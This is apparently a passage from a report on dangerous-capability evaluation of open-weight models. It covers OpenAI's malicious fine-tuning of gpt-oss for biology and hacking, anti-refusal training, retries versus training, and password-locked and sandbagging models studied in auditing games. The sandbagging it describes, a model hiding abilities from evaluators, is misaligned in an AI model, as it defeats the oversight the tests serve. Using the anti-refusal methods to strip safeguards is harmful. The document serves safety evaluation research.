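Another check is to ask harmless questions that require similar knowledge. If a model does well on them but fails the dangerous versions, refusal is a likely explanation. WMDP does this for biology, chemistry and hacking, and the defensive tasks did it for Fable and Sol. But the harmless questions may be easier than the dangerous ones, and a model that knows the relevant facts may still be unable to carry out an attack.

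Testers can score a model on a multiple-choice question even when its most likely response is a refusal. Dombrowski and colleagues did this by calculating how likely each model was to begin its response with A, B, C or D and counting the most likely letter as its answer. This works only for multiple-choice questions, and only for testers who can see the model's probabilities, which a closed model's developer may not reveal.

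Developers can check a refusal-free variant for damage by giving it and the original model the same harmless tasks. These should be similar in form to the dangerous test. If that test requires hours of work with tools, trivia questions will not show whether the variant has become worse at long tasks. Developers can also read the variant's reasoning for signs that it is holding back.

Finally, the developer can estimate X by giving the variant the 40 questions that the released model refused. It should also give the variant the other 60. Suppose the variant gets 10 of the 40 right and 45 of the 60, while the released model got 50 of the 60. The variant alone scores 55%, but the developer can combine its 10 correct answers on the refused questions with the released model's 50, which gives 60%. Even 60% may be too low, because the variant did worse than the released model on the other 60 questions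 and may also have missed some of the 40 that the released model could have answered.

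## How much fine-tuning adds once refusals are gone

A developer that has accurately scored a refusal-free model still does not know what the model could do after training for the dangerous task. If that training usually adds little, testing a refusal-free model with good tools is nearly as informative as the test of a fine-tuned model that Adler wants, and much cheaper. If it adds a lot, a developer that skips it could rate a model below a threshold that attackers can easily train it to exceed.

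Before-and-after comparisons often combine several changes. Suppose a released model scores 5% on a biology test because it refuses most of the questions. A refusal-free copy scores 35%. The copy scores 45% with a web browser, and 50% after training on biology problems. The total gain is then:

45 points = 30 from ending refusals + 10 from the browser + 5 from training for the task

A developer that had already tested the refusal-free copy with a browser would have missed only the last 5 points of the increase. An outsider who compared only the first and last versions could still truthfully report that fine-tuning and a browser had raised the score tenfold.

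### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to separate these gains for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models. They trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release these copies, and it asked outsiders, including METR, to review the method.

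The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used its own best methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Few attackers could match these methods. The researchers also noted that a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of the data.

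The researchers trained gpt-oss in two ways. Anti-refusal training brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks, such as a set of difficult science questions. Domain training then aimed to improve the model at one dangerous subject. For biology, it practised on specialist problems with a web browser, and for hacking, it practised on competition challenges with a command line. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and they did not expect a little more training to change that.

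They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3. They used a refusal-free version for biology and the ordinary version for hacking, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that appeared to be built on DeepSeek R1.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both subjects. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 on the same tests, OpenAI could argue that it was below High too. This argument needs only o3's existing results, so it works even though OpenAI never reported how o3 would score after similar training. However, OpenAI had said in July 2025 that its earlier models were already close to High in biology. A test that slightly underestimated the fine-tuned gpt-oss could therefore have wrongly placed it below High.

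### Biology results

The researchers used four main biology tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80%, for the experts' most common answers | One point above o3 |
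| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54%, at the 80th percentile | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below o3 |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After training, it passed the expert score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of a web browser, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much knowledge fine-tuning added. A developer could get most of that improvement at level four, with a refusal-free variant and good tools.

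The low expert score also makes the result less striking. The test grades long answers against detailed marking guides, and a language model can write at length on any topic it doesn't refuse to discuss. Finding a mistake in a laboratory procedure was harder. The researchers found early on that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at this and created training data specifically to improve it, but the model still fell short.

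Of the four tests, gpt-oss refused often only on Gryphon Free Response, so removing refusals could not have raised the other three scores much. Any large gains on those three had to come from the browser or the training. Their effects are hard to separate because OpenAI gave the model a browser and also trained it to search better.

Using the fine-tuned model's most common answer from many attempts did not improve its results on the tacit-knowledge and troubleshooting questions. If a model lacks a fact or has learned it incorrectly, asking again will often produce the same mistake.

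SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss trailed o3 by a wider margin, scoring lower on three of four.

### Hacking results

The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text called a flag. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges, including all the high-school and college ones, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher.

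OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps. It rated four of them easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints, so none could carry out such an attack alone. We can learn little from this about how much fine-tuning adds, because a model that went from completing a tenth of an attack to half of it would have scored zero both times.

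Removing refusals and browsing the web, the two main sources of improvement in biology, did not help with hacking. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking challenges. It did not try to use its browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with knowledge of hacking. It misjudged how long commands would take, formatted its requests to tools incorrectly, or gave up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, and the researchers were not surprised that practice on hacking challenges did little to correct these habits.

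They also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it propose several next steps and choose the best one. None of the alternatives added more than four percentage points or brought the model up to o3's level.

An attacker can also keep trying until an attack succeeds. The researchers estimated the effect of this with a formula:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

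Here p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α measures how much a new attempt differs from the last. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to fail the same way each time. For example, a model with a 20% chance per attempt needs seven attempts to have at least a 75% chance of success if the attempts are independent, and 39 if α is 0.5.

The researchers fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably alert its defenders.

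### What the gpt-oss study may have missed

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either subject even after fine-tuning with the company's "field-leading training stack", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues published the study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, on 5 August 2025 and wrote in the abstract that the findings had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference version, they replaced this with a statement that the findings led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

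The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. For example, the hacking set had many code-breaking puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers also used simple scaffolds, although others had improved results by dividing a long attack among several copies of a model. These limits matter more for hacking than for biology because many of the hacking failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools.

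They also did not try to restore knowledge that OpenAI had kept out of the model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, out of gpt-oss's training data and had roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. The researchers checked the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both, the two did about equally well in biology. This suggests that the halving made little difference and that an attacker could not gain much by putting ordinary biology text back. The comparison did not test restoring the hazardous documents that the filters had removed, which the researchers thought might produce further gains.

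The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others, so OpenAI probably overstated how much the release would add to what attackers already had. Even without correcting for this, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser.

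Small increases in risk can add up if every developer makes one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open-weight models to High or Critical without any single release appearing to matter. This is a reason to compare a fine-tuned model with a fixed threshold as well as with competing models.

### More attempts compared with more training

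*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study from earlier in 2025, seems to contradict the small gains in hacking. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues improved a hacking agent by more than 40% with eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, and tested it on 36 challenges from a competition for high-school students. The model originally solved 58% in a single attempt, so a gain of more than 40% means it reached at least 81%.

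Very little of this came from fine-tuning. The researchers tested five ways to improve the agent: making more attempts, allowing longer attempts, rewriting the prompt after each failure, redesigning the scaffold, and fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The counts of unsolved challenges show which of these helped:

| Method | Challenges unsolved, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, first estimate | 15.1 |
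| Ten attempts with the same prompt | 7.0 |
| Ten attempts, with the prompt rewritten after each failure | 6.7 |
| One attempt, second estimate | 16.2 |
| One attempt after shorter fine-tuning | 16.8 |
| One attempt after longer fine-tuning | 16.6 |

Giving the model ten attempts more than halved the number of unsolved challenges. Rewriting the prompt each time helped slightly more than trying again with the same one. Fine-tuning barely changed the number, and the changes were smaller than the difference between the two estimates for the original model. Wei and colleagues report that the version with shorter training consistently outperformed the original across different numbers of attempts, but their count of single-run failures shows no improvement.

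After longer training, the agent got stuck repeating the same command twice as often. The researchers say that such training makes a model's attempts less varied, so repeated attempts help less. Training also used about seven of the eight hours of computing, including the time spent on testing, which left enough for only three more attempts. With only eight hours, an attacker would do better to skip the training and use the time for more attempts.

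The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. OpenAI calculated its hacking scores over twelve attempts, while Wei and colleagues used a single attempt as their baseline, so the original gpt-oss's scores already included much of the benefit that Wei and colleagues measured. If OpenAI had also compared one attempt by the original model with twelve by the fine-tuned one, it would probably have reported a much larger improvement, mostly due to the extra attempts rather than the training.

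Retries help in these competitions because the agent can start again from the same position and knows at once whether it has found the flag. An attacker has the same advantages when looking for flaws in a copy of a program, but loses them on a live network that locks an account after several failed logins. The advantages are also much weaker in biology, where checking an answer may take days of laboratory work. For attackers with only one chance, a gain from fine-tuning would matter more than the same gain from retries, but Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning added almost nothing in single attempts.

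### Abilities that a model has learned to hide

Fine-tuning can add a lot when a model has an ability but does not use it. Refusal is a visible example. Researchers have also created models that give poor answers despite being able to give better ones, to see how much training is needed to restore the ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained small models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to perform well only when a prompt contained a secret password. Without the password, the models imitated the answers of a weaker model. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. They could measure how much of the hidden ability this recovered by comparing the results with each model's performance when given the password.

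On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge took hundreds of examples, perhaps because the letter of the correct option contains much less information than a complete solution. Training on one group of problems also recovered hidden performance on others, sometimes even when the researchers had locked those with a different password.

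The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Locked models trained on a weaker model's solutions did better than that weaker model but never reached their full ability, however many examples they received. On one task, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, even good examples did not restore a model's full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. Developers could face this problem if a model became better than their experts at biology. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, they could still often recover the ability by rewarding the model for them.

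These results probably overstate how easily fine-tuning would recover an ability that a model deliberately hid. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), further training and even prompting easily unlock password-locked models, so success on them is weak evidence about models that are harder to unlock.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team prepared five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. The others were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that made them look suspicious. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when it could train them.

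Fine-tuning was much more useful for restoring hidden performance than for identifying which models had hidden it. After fine-tuning on one correct solution to a test problem, Cedar always did better than it had with the password. The second team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. Fine-tuning would therefore have added more than 20 points beyond the ability Oak was known to be hiding.

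Some models that were not sandbagging improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. The second team tested each model at several stages of training and kept the version that scored highest on the test itself. This makes the gains look larger, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Still, a developer that saw a 10-point increase after such training could not tell whether its model had been sandbagging or had only needed an example of what the testers wanted.

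Noughts and crosses gave the clearest example of a misleading gain. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time. Their opponent always made the same moves, so the models only had to repeat the winning moves they had seen. A test of dangerous capabilities could give a misleading result in the same way if its questions were too similar to the training examples. OpenAI tried to prevent this in its hacking tests by blocking websites that contained solutions to the challenges.

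Anti-refusal training had unlocked hidden ability in several earlier studies, but in the auditing game it improved no model's performance and made performance worse on most tests, even though refusals fell almost to zero. A developer that relies on a refusal-free variant may therefore miss an ability that a model hides by giving wrong answers. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task being tested to remove possible sandbagging, although this cannot prove that a model was sandbagging.

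Their results are also a problem for developers who want to fine-tune on harmless tasks instead of dangerous ones. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on almost any one of them improved its scores on most of them. Oak underperformed only at hacking, and training it on other subjects did not raise its hacking score. If a model underperformed only on questions about biological weapons, a developer that trained it on ordinary chemistry could easily miss the underperformance.

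### Knowledge missing from the model

Fine-tuning works differently when the model never learned the relevant facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had filtered out text on dangerous biology. The filters removed 5% to 9% of the documents, depending on the version and the stage of training. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats.

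The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered one. Safeguards the researchers had added after the main training broke down much sooner, and some failed even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology.

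This is strong evidence that a short fine-tuning run cannot easily replace knowledge that was missing from the start. A model learns such knowledge from many documents over a long training run, and 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text used to train these models. The evidence is weaker for what a wealthy attacker could do. The longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost hundreds of dollars, while OpenAI assumed that an attacker targeting gpt-oss could spend over a million dollars.

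Tests of biothreat knowledge can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer when shown only the options, and also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. Without these precautions, fine-tuning could have raised scores by teaching a model to recognise correct answers by how they were written.

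When given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous knowledge that they could not answer from memory. When the researchers combined such passages with fine-tuning, every defence they tried failed. A browser can therefore partly replace knowledge that the developer removed, which fits OpenAI's finding that browsing accounted for much of the improvement in biology. However, the researchers point out that a person could often find the same information with a search tool, so the model may add little to what the person could already do.

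Filtering may work less well for models trained on biological sequences such as DNA than for the text models studied in *Deep Ignorance*. Developers of biological models have started to leave out data that could be misused, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning might still recover harmful abilities. The researchers could also use the internal workings of one of these models, Evo 2, to predict how dangerous a virus would be without any fine-tuning, about as well as with a model that had seen the unfiltered data. Evo 2 may have learned general patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses, whereas a fact about one particular experiment is harder to work out from related text.

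### What makes the gain large or small

How much a model gains from fine-tuning depends partly on how well its developer has already trained it. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss with extensive reinforcement learning before release and then used the same methods to attack it, so those methods may have had little left to add. A developer with weaker training methods should not assume that its model would gain as little, because a skilled outsider could give that model training it has never had. The gpt-oss study did not test this possibility on DeepSeek R1 or the other open-weight models.

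Removing refusals can raise a model's capability score more if the model often refused to begin with. *BioTIER* (2026) compares how well models refuse dangerous biology requests. gpt-oss-120b scored 47.1%, the highest of the open-weight models compared, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 5.6%. If an outsider reports that fine-tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's capability score by 30 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 10, DeepSeek-V3.1 may still have gained more actual ability.

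gpt-oss gained less in hacking than in biology, even though hacking should be easier to train for. A computer can check the answer to a hacking challenge, so an attacker can let a model practise thousands of times without paying an expert to mark its work, whereas biology problems usually need expert answers or marking. The smaller gain in hacking is probably because the model's weakness lay in general skills, such as managing time and tools, which 264 challenges were too few to change, while its gains in biology came mainly from no longer refusing and from having access to information.

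A model that knows a subject but has never seen a test's format can improve after one or two examples, while a model that lacks the facts needs a large amount of text or a way to look them up. So when an outsider gets a large gain from a few examples, the model probably already had the ability, which matters when deciding whether the developer should have found it.

### Stronger models since gpt-oss

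The best closed models have far surpassed o3 since OpenAI used it for comparison, and OpenAI's own are now at High or Critical. A developer releasing a new open-weight model can no longer expect it to fall below o3, and a model that falls below the latest closed models could still reach High. The developer would have to measure the fine-tuned model directly against the High threshold.

Open-weight models have also improved. Researchers tested Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 and found that its dangerous capabilities were similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer requests about weapons. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the same researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 with less than $500 of computing. This is a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. A test at that price may show how cheaply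 an attacker can change a model's behaviour, but it cannot show the most an attacker with $1 million could get out of the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends treating worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release. It also argues that developers should consider the whole range of modified versions others might make, including merges with other models and smaller models that copy the original's abilities. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covered only some of these kinds of modification.

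A stronger model could gain either more or less from fine-tuning than gpt-oss did. Newer models have usually had more training on long tasks, which may leave less for an attacker to add. But they may also make better use of specialist data, because a model that already understands most of a subject has fewer gaps to fill. Even a gain of a few points could change a classification, because newer models are closer to the danger thresholds or already past them.

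Hacking tests can now measure a gain better than the cyber ranges on which every model scored zero. Kimi K3 got about halfway, on average, through the simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI used. If someone fine-tuned it for hacking and reran the test, even an improvement of a few steps could show up in the result.

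## When an outside result shows that a developer's testing fell short

When outsiders fine-tune a model and get a much higher score than its developer did, the developer may have tested carelessly. But the higher score can also come from an easier test, a newer training method or a budget that no likely attacker would have. It counts against the developer's thoroughness only so far as six conditions hold:

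1. Both sides tested the same version of the model.
2. They set it the same task and graded the answers in the same way.
3. The outsiders did not train the model on the test questions.
4. The developer could have known about the method and afforded it before release.
5. The attacker that the developer assumed could have done the same with the money, skill and access available.
6. The gap between the scores is large enough to change the decision about the threshold.

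Most of these are matters of degree. If the training data included a few test questions, for example, the case against the developer is weaker but may still stand.

### Comparing like with like

Before training anything, outsiders can check whether their setup matches the developer's by running the unmodified model through the developer's test. If the developer reported a score of 30 and the outsiders get 31, both sides are probably testing the same model in the same way. If the outsiders get 45, something other than training explains 15 points of any gain they later report over the developer's score.

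Small differences between versions are common. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final copy of gpt-oss and warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with the model card's, which come from the released version.

Grading can make a much larger difference. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman recounts that Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. If an outsider had published the higher score first, the model would have seemed almost five times as capable as DeepMind had reported.

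Training on the test questions is harder to detect. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that the resulting rise in score looks the same as real improvement on every measure that people normally watch during training. Outsiders can guard against this by holding some questions out of training, or by writing new ones after collecting the training data. They don't need to avoid the subject of the test, since an attacker would study it too. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes training on related tasks, which is legitimate, from training on the test items themselves. Its researchers searched about six million training examples for overlap with their tests.

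### What the developer could have done

A developer can't use a method that nobody has invented, but it should know the methods commonly used at universities and other companies, even those its own safety team has never tried.

A developer's budget may differ from an attacker's. A large company has more money than most attackers, but it need not spend it all on testing. A small developer may be unable to afford work that a state could easily do. In that case, a high score from a state laboratory would not prove that the developer tested carelessly, although the developer did release a model without knowing what a state could do with it.

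OpenAI set such a limit for gpt-oss. METR gives an example that fell outside the threat OpenAI asked reviewers to consider, in which a biology start-up retrains the model heavily and publishes the weights for others to build on. A high score from the start-up's model would not show that OpenAI had done its chosen test badly, but anyone could download that model, including people who could not have trained it themselves.

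Whether the gap is large enough depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 50, a rise from 10 to 40 changes nothing, but a rise from 48 to 53 might delay a release. Outsiders often don't know the threshold. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI eventually replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share them, so a university group that got a higher score from gpt-oss could not tell whether the score would have changed OpenAI's decision.

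### Revealing an ability and creating one

Even when the scores are comparable, the training examples used in fine-tuning may have either brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to use it, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not.

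The scores alone do not settle which happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training and similar improvement during it. They propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb. Before the model trains on each example, the researchers record how surprised it is by the correct answer, which is a low number if the model thought that answer likely. They compare this with how surprised the finished model is by new examples:

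information absorbed = sum over all training examples of (surprise before training on that example − finished model's average surprise on new examples)

Surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. A model that guesses among four options assigns the correct one a probability of 25%, so the surprise is 2 bits. If it assigns 50%, the surprise is 1 bit.

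Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 1. The first drops to 1 after five examples and stays there, so it has absorbed 5 × 1 = 5 bits. The second improves steadily over a thousand examples, averaging half a bit above its final loss, so it has absorbed 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first model probably only needed to be shown what the testers wanted, while the second had to learn much more.

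Donoway and colleagues give no cut-off between the two, and the result depends partly on the training method. Their paper supports the idea with simplified mathematical examples and leaves the experiments to a companion paper. One example shows why teaching takes so much data. If a task requires 50 separate facts and each training example contains one of them at random, covering every fact takes about 225 training examples on average.

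The number of examples is therefore useful evidence even without the full calculation. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) treats fine-tuning as eliciting an ability when a few dozen or a few hundred question-and-answer pairs help a model answer new questions on unrelated subjects, since the pairs cannot have contained those answers. The password-locked models were an extreme case, because one good example could restore most of their hidden performance.

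A quick early gain in score can still mislead. A model that loses marks for putting its answers in the wrong format may fix this after a few examples but need thousands more to learn the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that learning the format is not mistaken for skill.

A model may partly know a fact before it is fine-tuned. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model that learned to match medical terms with their identification codes. By its tenth pass through the data, it had reached 100% accuracy on the pairs it had half known beforehand, but it was still learning the others towards the twentieth. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out some test answers that a model already partly knew and teach it others.

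Outsiders can also give a weaker model the same training. If it gains as much and scores nearly as high, the training data probably supplied most of the ability. If only the stronger model improves, it was probably using an ability it already had, although it may have learned faster. Both models need the same training data because a single model can get very different scores after training on different sets of reasoning problems, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026).

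### Blame and risk

If the ability was already in the model, the developer had access to it before release and failed to find it. But if outsiders created the ability with data they spent a year collecting, the developer could have tested the model thoroughly and found nothing.

An attack does the same harm whether the attacker brought out an ability hidden in the model or taught it a new one. The risk depends on how much the modified model can do and how many people could make it. The distinction still gives some guidance about how many people could, since Donoway and colleagues note that a hidden ability may need little data and computing to bring out, while the barrier to teaching a new one is higher and easier to predict.

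Teaching a model a new ability can also be cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models originally trained without viral proteins. To predict a viral family's proteins well, the models needed data from that family, and training on other families did not readily transfer. This suggests that the added training taught them something new. Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80, though the cost rose with model size. A developer that skipped this test before publishing such a model can hardly excuse itself by saying that outsiders had to create the ability, because the test would have cost so little.

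### Three charges against a developer

People who cite a high outside score often run together three complaints that need different evidence.

The most serious charge is that the developer broke its own framework. To support it, critics have to compare what the developer promised with what it did, and they may not need an outside score. A company that promised to test a fine-tuned version and never made one broke its promise, even if fine-tuning would have added nothing. Vague promises make the charge harder to prove. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI cites a standard of testing for "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". A developer that tested no modified versions would clearly fail this standard, but one that tested a few cheap modifications could argue that it had passed.

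A developer may also have kept every promise in a weak framework. Stein-Perlman considers the companies' frameworks "quite weak or at least vague". In such a case, the policy is at fault, and an outside score is some of the best evidence against it because it shows what the policy allowed. Accusing the safety team of breaking the rules would be wrong, and the company could easily reply that the team had followed them.

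Alternatively, the developer may have tested well, but a later method, tool or dataset made the outside result possible. In that case, the release decision was reasonable at the time, but the old score no longer reflects the risk. The developer of a closed model should test it again and strengthen its safeguards if necessary. With an open-weight model, the developer can only warn people and leave a wider safety margin in its next release.

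### Two invented cases

Suppose the developer from the earlier example publishes its model's weights because the refusal-free variant scored 30, below the warning level of 50. In its framework, the developer assumes an attacker who can train a model and has $50,000 to spend, but it does no fine-tuning of its own.

A month later, a university group runs the same test on the unmodified variant and gets a score of 31. It then spends $5,000 training the model on 200 solved textbook problems, none of which appear in the test, using a method that has been common for years. The score rises to 60. Training on just the first 20 problems raises it to 52. A weaker model given the same training improves only from 12 to 16.

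This result shows that the developer's testing fell short. The score crosses the warning level, the group spent a tenth of the assumed attacker's budget, and the developer could have done the same work before release. The rapid gain and the weaker model's poor result suggest that the model already had the ability. However, the test has only a hundred questions. If they are a random sample of such problems, a score of 60 is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 50% to 69%, so the group should repeat the test with new questions. A final score of 53 would have been much weaker evidence.

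What the developer can be faulted for depends on its framework. If the developer promised to fine-tune open-weight models before release, it broke that promise. If it promised only to consider a range of techniques, it may have kept its word, but the framework was too weak.

Now suppose another developer starts from the same score of 30, with the same warning level and assumed attacker. It spends $50,000 on fine-tuning with the best published methods, reaches 41 and publishes the weights. Fourteen months later, a biotechnology company reports a score of 66. It paid specialists $2 million to write 40,000 new problems, and it used a training method that appeared six months after the model's release.

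The company then discovers that ten of the test questions were in its training data, and that the model answered all ten correctly. It got 56 of the other 90 right, or 62%, so the leak does not explain the result. But a weaker model given the same training gains 43 points, rising from 12 to 55, while the stronger model gains 36, so most of the ability probably came from the new problems.

This result does not show that the developer tested carelessly. The developer tried fine-tuning, spent as much as it assumed an attacker would, and could not have used a method that did not yet exist. Critics could still argue that the framework set the spending limit too low, at $50,000, or that it accepted too small a margin, nine points, for a model the developer could never withdraw. Anyone estimating today's risk should use the higher score, especially if the company publishes its own version, because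 an attacker could then get it without spending $2 million.

### Published disputes

The clearest published example of outsiders modifying a model and challenging a developer's safeguard is the work on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers had kept its training data free of genomes from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on a small set of related viruses. After less than an hour on one high-end chip, the model predicted the excluded type about as well as harmless sequences from its original training, according to *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

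Several of the conditions hold. The researchers started from a released version, trained on relatives of the viruses they tested, and used a familiar method that almost any attacker with the necessary skill could afford. The result also suggests that Evo 2 already had some of the necessary ability, since training on one group of viruses carried over to another. Training carried over much less readily in the protein models, but those are different models and were tested differently.

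The dispute fails because the researchers did not test a dangerous task or show that the model crossed a threshold for withholding it. They measured how well the model predicts a genetic sequence, and such a score doesn't show how close the model is to helping someone design a working virus. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, the study behind the post, also tested predictions about mutations and virulence, which are closer to a dangerous use but still short of one. The result is strong evidence that the filtering was easy to undo, but it does not show that the developers missed a score that should have stopped the release. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that leaving out data slows or deters attackers without blocking them.

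Stein-Perlman describes two disputes that involve better elicitation but no reported fine-tuning. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had earlier measured Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. The difference between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models, and METR's earlier result meant that a better method already existed. But Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, and it is not clear that a score of 0.51 would have changed any decision.

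The other dispute concerns Meta's hacking tests. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says the model still lacked dangerous hacking abilities, so the gap would not have changed a correct decision about the threshold. But he calls Meta's reasoning totally wrong, because Meta had used the low scores to rule those abilities out. Judging a test only by the decision it led to can miss faulty reasoning, because a developer can reach the right decision by luck. It may then use the same poor method on a later model that is dangerous.

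Before gpt-oss was released, there was no outside score to compare with OpenAI's. OpenAI said that fine-tuning the model for dangerous tasks took so many resources that it invited outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. METR found that OpenAI had fully carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. The remaining one was to state clearly what would qualify a model as High capability.

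None of these disputes meets all six conditions. Evo 2 comes closest among the modified models, and its main lesson concerns a safeguard.

### Finding that a model will help

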